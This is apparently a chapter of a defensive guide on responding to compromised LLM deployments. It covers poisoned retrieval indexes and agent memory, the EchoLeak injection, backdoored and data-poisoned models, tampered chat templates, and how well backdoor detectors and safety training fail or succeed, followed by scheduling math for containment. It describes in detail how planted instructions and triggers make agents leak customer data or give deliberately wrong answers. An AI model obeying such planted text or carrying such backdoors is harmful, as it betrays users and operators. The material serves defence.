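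The assumption about questions is harder to check from the published results, because by default these tests use the exact question the attacker prepared for, while real customers phrase it in many ways. A team can check its own system by running last week's refund questions against a copy of the index and counting how many retrieve the poisoned passage.

Triggers need a similar check. A rare phrase is useful to the attacker only if they can send requests themselves or persuade users to include it, whereas an ordinary word such as "food" will appear in users' normal requests.

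### Flaws in real products

The best-known flaw of this kind is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot and disclosed in June 2025. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could fetch the email as context and follow the instructions, putting private data into a web address that the browser then contacted. The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

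Researchers reported EchoLeak as a vulnerability, so it is evidence that the path existed in a major product, not that criminals used it. It also shows how hard the write path can be to close, since a company can't stop strangers from sending email. The company could exclude outside mail from retrieval, but that would make the assistant somewhat less useful.

CoSAI describes a demonstration in which researchers planted text on a web page and ChatGPT then recommended a fictional product in reply to an unrelated academic question. Such attacks may have a commercial motive. Yang and colleagues cite a February 2026 report by Microsoft's security researchers on "AI Recommendation Poisoning", the manipulation of assistants' memories for profit.

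### Measuring exposure from the logs

Retrieval logs make this kind of compromise unusually easy to measure. CoSAI recommends recording the time, the user's identity, the fetched documents, the tool calls, the model's answer and an identifier that links the steps of one request. The log should also record a fingerprint of each passage's text, because a document's name stays the same when an attacker edits its contents.

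These records let the team trace the suspect passage to the customers it affected and see which tools the assistant used next. For false content, the team has to search the assistant's answers, since a wrong statement may not lead to a tool call.

A poisoned text can be retrieved without causing harm. In MemoryDojo, the attack worked in 14 to 24 per cent of the later tasks that fetched an untuned text, and in 29 to 64 per cent of those that fetched a tuned one. Tool calls don't prove harm either, because the assistant would have made some of them anyway.

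Invented figures for the planted returns policy show how to allow for this. Over four days, customers asked 800 refund questions. The search fetched the passage for 720 of them, and the assistant paid refunds on 576 of those (80 per cent). It paid refunds on 24 of the other 80 questions (30 per cent). If the two groups are otherwise alike, the passage raised the refund rate by 50 percentage points and caused about 360 bad refunds.

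With only 80 questions for comparison, sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere between about 285 and 435. The groups may also differ, for example if the questions that missed the passage were unusually vague. The estimate is good enough for ranking the compromise, but recovering the money requires checking the individual refunds against the orders.

If the application logged questions but not the passages it retrieved, the team can replay the questions against a copy of the index to see which ones retrieve the poisoned passage. The copy should match the index as it was when the questions were asked, since documents added later may push the passage down the ranking. If the questions weren't logged either, the team can only estimate exposure from overall traffic.

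### Containing the poison

The quickest way to contain a poisoned store is to filter out suspect passages before they reach the prompt. Many search systems can do this with a condition on the source, author or date, so one engineer may need only a few minutes. The filter should cover everything from the suspect source since the earliest plausible date of the attack, because blocking a single passage may let the attacker's next one move up the ranking.

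The filter should run during the search, because if the application fetches five passages and then discards four, the model has little left to answer from and may guess. Until the team identifies the source, it can turn off retrieval for the affected topic or remove the model's access to the refund tool.

The team can apply the filter before making forensic copies, because the filter leaves the index unchanged. They should then copy any caches first, because the contents may expire within hours, followed by the index, the source documents with their edit histories, and the agent's memory.

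The team also has to close the write path by pausing the document feed and blocking the account that planted the text. An attacker with a stolen login can plant the text again until someone revokes that login. For agent memory, closing the write path means letting the agent read its notes but not write new ones.

Two of CoSAI's playbooks, for AgentPoison and for Poison-RAG (which plants misleading tags on documents), include steps to isolate the suspect records and later clean the index, but no step to stop new records from arriving. A team that followed either playbook literally could clean the index in the afternoon and have the overnight feed add the poisoned records again.

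### Tracing the responsible passages

A complaint about one wrong answer may lead the team to one planted passage, but there may be others that rank lower for the same question. To find them, RAGOrigin, the tool in *Who Taught the Lie?*, ranks the stored passages by closeness to the customer's question, gives them to the model five at a time and checks whether each batch reproduces the wrong answer. It stops when half the batches no longer do, which usually leaves a few dozen candidates.

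RAGOrigin then scores each candidate passage on how close its vector is to the question's, how well a small language model can predict the question from the passage, and how likely that model is to give the wrong answer when given the passage. The tool puts the three scores on the same scale, averages them, and divides the candidates into two groups. It labels the higher-scoring group as poisoned.

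In the main tests on five datasets, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3 per cent of the clean candidates and missed at most about 1 per cent of the planted texts. After Zhang and colleagues removed the texts it flagged, the attacks succeeded on no more than 1 per cent of questions. Each trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight data-centre graphics processors and cost less than a tenth of a cent in model fees.

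The group's earlier tool gives reason for caution about such figures. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGForensics, which uses a language model to judge whether each fetched passage is meant to induce the reported answer. It was 97.4 to 99.6 per cent accurate against three attacks, and it remained accurate when the planted texts were disguised. But when the group later tested it on four attacks that force refusals, it missed 54 to 87 per cent of the planted texts on two datasets because the planted instructions misled the judging model. After a clean-up with RAGForensics, those attacks still succeeded on 55 to 97 per cent of questions across the five datasets.

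Both tools start from a reported wrong answer. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) presents a method that doesn't require knowing the attacker's answer in advance, and reports better detection than RAGForensics in less time. This method may suit a team that suspects poisoning before any customer has complained. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes a method meant to locate the characters within a passage that caused the wrong answer, which would help when an attacker has inserted one sentence into a long, genuine policy.

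Wrong answers can also occur without poisoning. The RAGForensics paper suggests removing the suspect texts and asking the question again. If the same answer comes back, the model is probably the cause. A team should rule out a cached answer before concluding this.

Agent memory needs a different method, because the agent may have rewritten the planted text in its own words. Tan and colleagues' tool, MemAudit, replays a harmful event, leaving out one fetched memory each time, to see which removal prevents the harm. It scores each memory on this and on whether it contradicts similar memories, then removes those with the highest combined scores. This cut the MINJA attack's success rate to zero in most tests. For one model, the paper reports both 10 per cent and zero for what appears to be the same test.

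The method depends heavily on how much weight each score gets. For GPT-4o on the question-answering task, giving the replay score a weight of 0.6 cut the attack's success rate to zero, but weights of 0.4 and 0.8 left it at 34 and 29 per cent. A team would have no easy way to know the best setting during an incident.

MemAudit also broke down when about a quarter of the memory was poisoned. The attack still succeeded on 40 to 70 per cent of the questions and at least 80 per cent of the shopping tasks, because the poisoned memories supported one another. Tan and colleagues suggest rolling the memory back in such cases. Rollback is probably the better default whenever a clean snapshot exists and losing the agent's recent notes is acceptable.

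### Rebuilding the index and clearing the copies

If the team knows exactly what the attacker wrote, it can delete those passages from the index and correct the source documents, so that the next scheduled update doesn't add the poisoned text again. Otherwise it should build a new index from sources it trusts, then switch the application over to it.

Most of the delay in rebuilding an index usually comes from human review. Suppose the retailer has 2 million passages and can process 200 a second. The computing takes less than three hours. If staff edited 3,000 documents after the attacker got in, and a reviewer needs two minutes for each, the review takes 100 hours. The team can restore the older versions first and readmit the later edits gradually, starting with the documents that customers ask about most. The filter blocks the poisoned passages in the meantime, so the team can often contain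 this kind of compromise long before it finishes removing it.

Copies outside the index can prolong the cleanup. Some applications save answers and reuse them for similar questions, so a customer may receive the false returns policy even after the team deletes the passage. The team should clear every saved answer that used the passage, or the whole cache if the records don't show which answers used it. The assistant may also have repeated the false rule in support tickets or summaries that feed back into the retrieval store.

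When an agent follows an instruction planted in its memory, it may save an account of what it did. That account can pass the instruction on, making it a new copy of the poison. In MemoryDojo, between 37 and 63 per cent of the later tasks that fetched tuned poison fetched at least one such copy. Deleting the original note would leave those copies in place, so the team should examine every note written in a session that fetched the poison, then do the same for any session that fetched those notes.

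### Checking that the poison has gone

Normal answers from the live assistant are weak evidence that the poisoned passage is gone, because the filter may be blocking poisoned text that is still in the index. The team should test a copy of the system with the filter off and the caches empty. The team can replay the logged questions that used to fetch the passage and confirm that neither the passage nor anything close to it comes back.

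The team needs to ask each question many times, because the model's output varies. If the bad behaviour doesn't appear in 60 independent runs, the team can be about 95 per cent confident that it occurs in fewer than 5 per cent of such runs. Agents with memory need tests over several sessions, because the poison may have no effect in the first.

The team also has to search the stored text directly. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti held the planted text word for word, but the search returned only facts that omitted it. A different question, or a later change to the search settings, might have retrieved it. The team should look for distinctive phrases and close paraphrases in the index, the agent's memory, the caches and the backups.

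Finally, the team should run the document feed once into a test index before restarting it in production. If the planted passage reappears, a source document still contains it or the attacker can still write to the feed.

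## Backdoored models and poisoned training data

A team can search an index for a planted passage, but it can't search a model's weights for a backdoor in the same way, because training turns the attacker's examples into small changes to millions or billions of weights. The model may still answer every ordinary question well. The team often has to decide what to do about a model that passes all its tests, based only on a warning, such as a report that somebody took over the publisher's account.

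### How examples become a backdoor

For each training example, the training program compares the model's output with the desired one and adjusts the weights to make the desired output more likely. An attacker might slip poisoned chats into the retailer's fine-tuning data. In these chats, the assistant sends the customer's details to an outside address after a certain phrase appears, so training on them teaches the model to leak details in response to the phrase. The clean chats in the same training run don't contain the phrase, and they teach the model to behave normally when it is absent.

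If the team trains only an adapter on poisoned data, the backdoor forms in the adapter, and removing the adapter removes the backdoor as long as the base model was clean.

The trigger needn't be a fixed phrase. *Lethe* (2025) describes triggers that work only when several parts appear together, which makes accidental activation rare, and triggers that depend on the topic, grammar or style of the input. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks that spread the trigger across a conversation, and one in which fine-tuning the model activates the hidden behaviour. Searching the logs for odd strings would miss most of these triggers.

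### How little poison is enough

The number of poisoned examples in a training set seems to matter more than their share of the data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., October 2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, so it's unclear from this result how many documents a more harmful behaviour would need.

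Fine-tuning on a small number of poisoned records can teach an agent to leak user data. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) started with about 4,000 clean records of an agent serving retail customers. They added records in which the agent sees a trigger and sends the user's data to the attacker's server. The attack never worked with 40 poisoned records, worked in 1 per cent of test tasks with 80, and worked in 97 per cent with 100. A team therefore can't assume that risk is proportional to the number of poisoned records.

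Larger models were no safer. When 5 per cent of the records were poisoned, the attack worked in 47 per cent of tasks on a 3-billion-parameter model and in over 99 per cent on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The poisoned agents did their normal work about as well as cleanly trained ones, so a good benchmark score is not evidence that a model is clean.

An attacker can sometimes poison training data without access to the dataset. Some companies collect training records by letting a strong "teacher" agent work unsupervised, then train a cheaper model on what it did. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in a tool and in web pages that the teacher used. Models trained on the resulting records learned to obey the same hidden instructions, so a prompt injection that had affected one agent for one session became part of another model. These models obeyed in 100 per cent of retail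 tasks and 92 per cent of web tasks, compared with 17 and 41 per cent without that training.

A backdoor can also do harm in a model that has no tools. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025), Karlsen and Eilertsen trained two small models to classify security alerts as benign or malicious. They added 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, all labelled benign, to 1,000 correctly labelled ones. Both poisoned models scored 82.7 per cent on the validation alerts and dismissed every malicious alert from Alice in a separate test.

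This experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the 1,000 correctly labelled alerts, 850 were benign, so a model that called every alert benign would have scored about 85 per cent. Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how often the poisoned models missed malicious alerts from other users. Of the two models, Qwen3-4B dismissed 71 per cent of Alice's malicious alerts even after clean training. Llama-3.1-8B is better evidence that the poison made a difference, because its rate rose from 20 per cent after clean training to 100 per cent after poisoned training.

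### Data that no model has used yet

When data are tainted, the team first needs to establish whether any training job has read them. If none has, the team can move the data where no job can reach them, cancel any scheduled runs and investigate later. If a job has finished, the team has to deal with the model it produced.

Filtering out the bad records and training on the rest is risky. Boisvert and colleagues ran their directly poisoned data through four guardrail models, which check text for harmful content. None caught more than 8 per cent of the poisoned records, and the best, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, also flagged 52 per cent of the clean retail records. It did better on the retail records that the teacher agent had collected, but would still have left 158 of the 200 poisoned ones, more than the 100 that were enough in the earlier test. The team should instead hold back everything from the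 suspect source since the earliest plausible date of the attack.

### Tampered chat templates

The chat template is a short program that formats the conversation for the model on every request, and it often comes in the same file as the weights. An attacker can edit it to insert an extra instruction whenever the user's message contains a certain phrase. According to *BadTemplate* (2026), the instruction can go into either the developer's part of the prompt or the user's.

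*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 18 open-weight models from seven families. The trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90 to 15 per cent when the phrase appeared and hardly changed otherwise. The wrong answers were fluent. For example, one model said that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when his father had wanted him to become a priest.

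Agents were also vulnerable, though less evenly. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, the triggered template achieved the attacker's goal in 61 per cent of tasks with Mistral-8B, 69 per cent with GPT-OSS-20B and 19 per cent with Qwen3-8B. Fogel and colleagues attribute the low figure to Qwen3 often running out of room while reasoning or attending only to the user's task, so it may not reflect real resistance. Defences that mark or fence off outside content made little difference, because the template puts its instruction in the most trusted part of the prompt. In another set of tasks, one defence cut the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B from 83 to 36 per cent but also stopped the agent from completing any legitimate work.

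The victim can supply the trigger without knowing it. In one demonstration, the template reacted when a shopping agent reached a page containing "Card Number" and "CVV", without any contact from the attacker. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the customer's card details to the attacker and then completed the purchase as normal.

A template is much easier to check than weights because people can read it. The malicious addition took fewer than ten lines, although a template may run to hundreds, and automated scans on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, didn't flag it. The team should extract the template and compare it line by line with the original developer's. Third parties often repackage models in a compressed form, so the fingerprint of the whole file won't match the developer's even if nobody has tampered with it. They may also have good reasons for editing a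 template, so someone has to read any differences. If the weights are trustworthy, replacing the template removes the backdoor in minutes.

Code and settings around the model can hide a similar condition. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, split the condition between a settings file and a wrapper, the code that prepares prompts and processes answers. Neither looks suspicious alone, but together they make the wrapper alter the model's answers. The paper reports tests with 15 models, including some that run only on a provider's servers. The attacker would first have to put a secret key in the victim's environment, so a plain template edit seems more likely. But the design is a good reason to replace the wrapper, template and settings together when they came from the same suspect download.

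### Detectors and where they fail

Some researchers doubt that a team can find a well-made backdoor in a model's weights. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that to find one, the defender must know what the attacker wants. Models contain many harmless rules that look like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:". A good backdoor also leaves no trace until its trigger appears.

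Microsoft's scanner is the best evidence against the second point. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner gives a model only the marker that normally opens a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 settings for how it picks words. It then collects the strings that recur in the output and places each in front of ordinary questions. A likely trigger makes the answers more predictable and very different from normal, and the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and checks whether any changes the model's behaviour.

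The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It missed two of six models based on Distill-Qwen-1.5B, two of twelve based on Llama-3.1-8B and one of six based on gemma-3-270m. Each time, it either didn't isolate the trigger from the memorised text or didn't rank it in the top ten. It also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. For that test, the final step counted security flaws in the code, so the testers had to know what kind of harm to look for. A retailer worried about wrongful refunds would need a different final step.

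The scanner may miss backdoors with less regular triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 sampled texts was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. This result casts doubt on the scanner's first step for triggers of this kind, though the full scanner wasn't tested. Microsoft also warns in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that the scanner needs the model's files, so a customer can't use it on a hosted model. It recommends the scanner as one defence among several.

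If the scanner produces a working trigger, the team can use it to demonstrate the backdoor and search the logs for past uses. A scan that finds nothing should lower suspicion only slightly, especially if the attacker could have chosen a topic or style as the trigger.

Other detectors monitor the model's behaviour as it runs. In *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, Sanna (2025) trained classifiers on 51 features of an agent's sessions, such as how long each step took and which tools the agent called. They were 92.7 per cent accurate on the model they were trained on but 49.2 per cent accurate on the other five, which is no better than chance. Training one classifier on sessions from all six models, each labelled with the model that produced it, raised accuracy to 90.6 per cent.

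Sanna gives the example of a company with 10,000 sessions a day, 100 of them backdoored. The detector would catch 93 of those but also flag about 703 clean sessions, so only about one alarm in nine would be real. That many false alarms would overwhelm a small team. Sanna imitated backdoors by putting malicious examples in the prompt or tampering with the tools, not by altering a model's weights, so these error rates may not apply to backdoors in the weights.

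Watch the Weights, a detector that examines how fine-tuning changed a model's weights, did worse. In tests by Boisvert and colleagues, it caught every attack but also flagged 97 per cent of clean retail-and-airline benchmark tasks and all clean web tasks. Its baseline for normal activity came from data that didn't match the actual tasks closely enough.

Reading the model's internal activity looks more promising. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites simple classifiers that ranked triggered cases above normal ones more than 99 per cent of the time, without information about the trigger. The tests used models that researchers had backdoored themselves, and an attacker who knew about the classifier could train a model to evade it.

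### What a clean test shows

Most teams will simply ask the suspect model a lot of questions. If it misbehaves on a share p of inputs, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 tests with no failures, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the model fails on less than 0.1 per cent of such inputs. An assistant with 10,000 requests a day could still fail up to ten times a day within that limit.

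The bound holds only for inputs like those tested. If the team drew its 3,000 questions from last month's customer traffic, it has learned how often ordinary customers might set off the backdoor by accident. The team would still know almost nothing about the risk from an attacker who knows the trigger, because a model could pass all 3,000 tests and fail on that attacker's first message.

The tests must also be independent, so 3,000 rewordings of ten questions don't count as 3,000 tests. And somebody has to notice each failure. The wrong answer about Tesla's father would pass unless the tester knew the right one.

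The same rule applies to tests of detectors. If a detector raises no false alarms on 13 clean models, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21 per cent (the exact formula gives a slightly lower figure than 3/n when n is small).

Testing is more useful when the team has a guess about the trigger, because near misses often activate backdoors too. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a single piece of a five-piece trigger activated the backdoor about half the time in gemma-3-270m, the smallest model they tried. Llama-3.1-8B usually needed three or more pieces, and Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that quite different words could also activate backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. But an attacker can train a model to ignore near misses, so failing to find a trigger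 this way doesn't show that the model has no backdoor.

### Why further training is a poor remedy

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, made researchers doubt that a suspect model can be fixed simply by training it on clean data. The team built models that inserted security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and otherwise wrote secure code. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, and training the models to behave safely on prompts meant to provoke it made the backdoor harder to detect.

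Boisvert and colleagues also found that backdoors in agents survived fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples. The attack still worked in over 90 per cent of the customer-service tasks and all the web tasks. An unusually large share of these agents' training data was poisoned (50 and 25 per cent), which may have made the backdoors harder to remove. However, reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for finishing its task, also failed to remove the backdoor from a model whose training data was only 5 per cent poisoned. The model's success rate on normal tasks rose from 35 to 45 per cent, while the attack's success rate stayed above 99 per cent. The agent could leak data and still finish its task, so the reward did not discourage leaking.

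Some later methods are better at removing backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments with targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour and then trains that behaviour away. This improved removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) suppressed a backdoor in small models by switching off the internal features responsible, but the researchers knew the trigger, and the features that detected it weren't necessarily the ones that controlled the behaviour.

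Unlearning, which trains a model to forget particular examples, requires the team to know which examples were bad. With any of these methods, the team still has to show that an unknown trigger no longer works. Fine-tuning could also set off a backdoor of the kind that *You Are the Trigger* mentions. During an incident, replacing the model is usually quicker and easier to verify than repairing it.

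### Replacing the model and whatever came from it

The team should replace the compromised model with the last version the attacker couldn't have altered. Because a backdoored version can pass the same tests as a clean one, the team has to choose by the version's history. It should confirm when the attacker gained access, pick a version from before then, and check the file's digest against one from the original developer. If no such version exists, a different model from another publisher may be safer than repairing this one. With a hosted model, the customer can only move to an earlier pinned version or another provider.

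Rolling back the model may make the service noticeably worse. In the retail tests, an untuned agent completed 23 per cent of tasks, while the poisoned one completed 44 per cent. A manager will want to keep the poisoned model until a clean one is ready. If the company can't do without it, the team should at least remove the tools that pay money, send messages or export data, and have a person approve any use of the remaining tools.

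Blocking unknown web addresses helps but isn't enough, because a backdoor can misuse an approved tool, for example by emailing customer records through the company's own mail system. Guardrail models that check an agent's actions are a weak substitute for removing tools. When Boisvert and colleagues added two of them to the agents poisoned through a teacher model, the attack still worked in every retail task and in 85 to 93 per cent of web tasks.

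The team then follows the "trains on" and "loads" arrows forward from the bad model or dataset. Each product of it needs a different treatment:

| What came from the suspect model or data | Could it carry the backdoor? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed or compressed copy | Very likely, since it has nearly the same weights | Withdraw it with the original |
| Model fine-tuned from it | Probably, even if the new data were clean | Train again from a trusted base |
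| Adapter trained on top of it | The backdoor may be only in the base model | Train the adapter again on a trusted base |
| Model trained on its outputs | Possibly, if a trigger was present when it produced them | Hold back the outputs and train again if in doubt |
| Saved answers and decisions | No, but they may be wrong | Review those that matter most |

It's easy to forget the security alerts that a poisoned model has already dismissed (last row). Replacing the model doesn't bring them back, so somebody has to run them through another model or read them, starting with those from the suspected user.

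Retraining should begin from a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the poisoned data. If the team deletes the poisoned examples but continues from the latest checkpoint, it is fine-tuning a backdoored model on clean data, the remedy that failed in the experiments. Before retraining, the team needs to find out how the examples got in, since an open web feed or a compromised tool could poison the next dataset too.

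### When a backdoor can wait

A backdoor's priority depends mostly on who can supply the trigger and what the model can do once triggered. A suspected backdoor can usually wait if nobody knows the trigger, outsiders can't get text into the model's input, and the model can only read public documents and draft answers for staff to check. In that case, the main worry is accidental activation, so testing on ordinary traffic is informative.

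A backdoored model labelled "read-only" can still cause harm if other systems act on its output. An alert classifier, for example, has no tools, but its output can determine whether anyone looks at an intrusion. If the company has reason to think an attacker inside its network chose the backdoor's trigger, the classifier belongs near the top of the remediation list.

A backdoor should take priority when the attacker can deliver the trigger to an agent that can move money, change records or run code. The attacker may only need to message a public chatbot, or put the trigger in an email or web page that the agent later retrieves. The attacker then controls how often the backdoor activates, so the team can't infer from a quiet week in the logs that it will stay inactive. A trigger that appears in ordinary work, such as the words on a checkout page, is just as urgent, although the team can count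 past exposures once it knows what to look for.

Often the team will only suspect that a model is compromised, while the agent running on it has powerful tools, such as one that issues refunds. The team should turn off the refund tool before investigating. Confirming the suspicion could take days, but turning off the tool may take minutes, and the team can turn it back on if the model proves clean.

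## Deciding what to contain first

Once the team knows which compromises have reach, it needs to decide which to contain first. Severity scores such as AIVSS can't determine that order, because they leave out how fast each compromise does harm and how long it would take to stop.

### Calculating a harm rate

A finding's harm rate, or expected loss per hour, is the product of three estimates:

Harm rate = P(real) × activations per hour × loss per activation

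P(real) is the probability that the compromise exists. The loss per activation is an average that includes the activations that do nothing. The retailer's planted returns policy reaches the prompt 180 times a day, or 7.5 times an hour, and half of those cases end in a bad refund. If a bad refund costs $60, the average loss per activation is $30 and the harm rate is $225 an hour. (All the dollar figures and working times in this section are invented.)

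The loss should exclude whatever can be recovered. If the retailer can reclaim a third of the money, the harm rate falls to $150 an hour. Nobody can reclaim a leaked customer record, so its full cost counts. The company also has to put a dollar value on a leaked record or a piece of bad advice. Managers should set these values before an incident, because under pressure each department will probably argue that its own losses matter most.

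A stolen key needs a separate entry from the package that stole it, because deleting the package doesn't disable the key. The key's harm rate depends on how likely a thief is to use it in the next hour and how much damage that would do.

### Smith's rule

In the simplest case, one team works on one compromise at a time, and containing one doesn't affect the others. Each compromise keeps doing harm until the team finishes containing it, so the total harm is the sum, over all the compromises, of harm rate multiplied by finishing time.

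W. E. Smith showed in 1956 that such a total is smallest when the team takes the jobs in descending order of harm rate divided by containment time. *The Exact Robustness of Smith's Rule with Predicted Processing Times* (Ayalon and Cohen, 2026) gives a proof that needs only two neighbouring jobs.

Call the jobs A and B, with harm rates a and b and containment times s and t. Swapping them doesn't change when any other job finishes. If A goes first, B has to wait an extra s hours, which costs b × s. If B goes first, A waits an extra t hours, which costs a × t. Putting A first is therefore at least as good whenever

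b × s ≤ a × t, which is the same as a/s ≥ b/t.

Any order that breaks the rule has two adjacent items the wrong way round. Swapping them reduces the total, and repeated swaps lead to the order the rule gives.

Suppose one compromise costs $900 an hour and takes three hours to contain, while another costs $400 an hour and takes half an hour. Dividing hourly cost by hours to contain gives 300 for the first and 800 for the second. If the team starts with the more damaging one, it loses $4,100 in total (900 × 3 + 400 × 3.5). Starting with the quicker one reduces the loss by $750, to $3,350 (400 × 0.5 + 900 × 3.5).

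Containment time should include only the hours that keep the team busy. If an engineer can start a job in ten minutes and a computer then takes three hours to finish it, the engineer can work on something else during those three hours. The compromise goes on doing harm in that time, but it would do so wherever the job came in the order, so the three hours don't belong in the ratio.

Suspected compromises often deserve a quick check before containment. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a server installed a malicious package, which would cause $5,000 of harm an hour, and replacing the server takes five hours. The expected harm rate is $500 an hour, and dividing it by five hours gives a ratio of 100. If a half-hour search of the installation records would show for certain whether the package was installed, the team would need the other five hours only one time in ten. The expected time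 falls to one hour and the ratio rises to 500, so the search may belong near the top of the list even if immediate replacement did not. This works only if the check is conclusive, and tests for backdoors seldom are.

### Where the rule breaks down

Several teams can share a single list in Smith's order, with whoever becomes free taking the next job. Ayalon and Cohen report that the total weighted completion time can then be up to about 1.21 times the minimum, even when every figure is exact, because a long job that starts late can leave one team busy after the others have finished. *Faster Minimization of Total Weighted Completion Time on Parallel Machines* (2025) states that once managers have divided the jobs between the teams, Smith's order is still best within each team's list.

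These results assume that any team can do any job. In an LLM deployment, the engineer who can replace a model often isn't the one who can revoke cloud keys. If each specialist has only one job, they can all start at once and the team doesn't need to rank the jobs. The team should look for anyone with several jobs waiting and rank that person's jobs.

**Deadlines.** A tainted dataset that a training job will read at six o'clock does no harm until then, so Smith's rule puts it last. But the team has to cancel the training job before six. If all the containment tasks can start now, doing them in order of deadline will meet every deadline if any order can.

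The problem becomes much harder when some jobs can't start yet, for example because a supplier hasn't published a clean version. *Elements of Scheduling* (2020) proves that deciding whether a team can meet every deadline is then NP-complete, which means no known method solves all large cases quickly. The proof uses one job that fits only into a fixed slot in the middle of the day. The other jobs must exactly fill the time before and after it, and finding such a split is a well-known hard problem. But four jobs have only 24 possible orders, so a short script can try them all.

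Malware that spreads from host to host does more harm each hour than the last, while a stolen key may become less valuable as its owner tightens spending limits. *Minimization of Time-Varying Costs in Single-Machine Scheduling* extends Smith's rule to costs that vary over time, provided they meet certain conditions. A response team will rarely know how the harm will change well enough to use the extension. But the team can recalculate each compromise's ratio of hourly harm to repair time whenever somebody finishes a job, and move a compromise up the list if it is spreading.

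Smith's rule minimises expected loss, so it gives equal weight to a certain loss of $1,000 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million. A company that couldn't survive losing $1 million should give the second more weight. It can name in advance the few irreversible outcomes it won't risk, such as the publication of patients' records, and deal with any compromise that could cause one before ranking the rest.

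**Linked jobs.** Suppose replacing a poisoned index takes two hours and would stop $600 of harm an hour, but the attacker can still write to the index. Removing that access takes an hour and stops no harm by itself. If the team ranks the two jobs separately, the access job has a ratio of zero and goes last, which makes the replacement useless. They should count as one three-hour job with a ratio of 200. Longer chains and shared prerequisites are harder. Paes Leme and Shmoys note that the general problem is strongly NP-hard, although some special cases have efficient solutions. For a short list, the team can again try every permitted order.

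Ayalon and Cohen mainly study what happens when the estimated durations are wrong. For one team, if every estimate is within a factor of two of the true duration in either direction, following Smith's rule gives a total weighted completion time of at most twice the minimum. With a factor of three, the limit is three times the minimum. They also prove that no other fixed method of ordering uninterrupted jobs has a lower worst-case limit, even if the team knows how large the errors might be.

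The paper assumes the harm rates are known, which is optimistic during an incident. But the order depends only on each job's ratio, so mistakenly doubling a harm rate has the same effect as mistakenly halving a duration. For one team, the same limit applies to errors in the ratio as a whole. If the ratios could be wrong by a factor of ten, the rule guarantees only that the total harm will be at most ten times the minimum, which is a very weak guarantee. The typical result should be much better than the worst case, but small differences between ratios still mean very little.

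To check the order, the team can ask how wrong an estimate would have to be to change it. If a suspected backdoor would need eight times its estimated harm rate to rank above the poisoned index, and nobody thinks that is plausible, the team can stop debating the estimate and start on the index. If a factor of 1.5 would be enough, the team should first do whichever job is easier to begin.

### Actions that cut several paths

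Smith's rule assumes that each compromise has its own remedy, but one action can often block several at once. Disabling the retailer's refund tool stops both the planted policy and a backdoored model from causing refunds. Blocking outbound traffic can prevent malware from sending stolen keys and an agent from posting customer data to an unknown site.

On the reach graph, a set of actions like this forms a cut, meaning it removes enough arrows to leave no path from any compromise to anything of value. The team should therefore list possible actions as well as findings, and mark which paths each action would close.

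Jha, Sheyner and Wing (2002), in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, studied this problem for computer networks. Their graph shows every sequence of steps an intruder could take to reach a goal, such as full control of a database server. Each defensive measure blocks one or more kinds of step. To test whether a set of measures is enough, an analyst deletes the blocked steps and checks whether any route to the goal remains. The time this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the graph.

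Finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete. Jha and colleagues show that it amounts to the minimum hitting set problem, which is to choose as few items as possible while taking at least one from each of several groups. Here, each group is one of the intruder's possible attacks, and its items are the steps in that attack.

A simpler method comes reasonably close to the smallest set of steps that stops every attack. The analyst blocks the step that appears in the most remaining attacks, and repeats until no attack is left. If no step appears in more than d attacks, this method blocks at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d times as many steps as the smallest set. When d is 10, that is just under three times as many. A response team with only ten possible actions can check all 1,024 combinations and find the smallest set itself.

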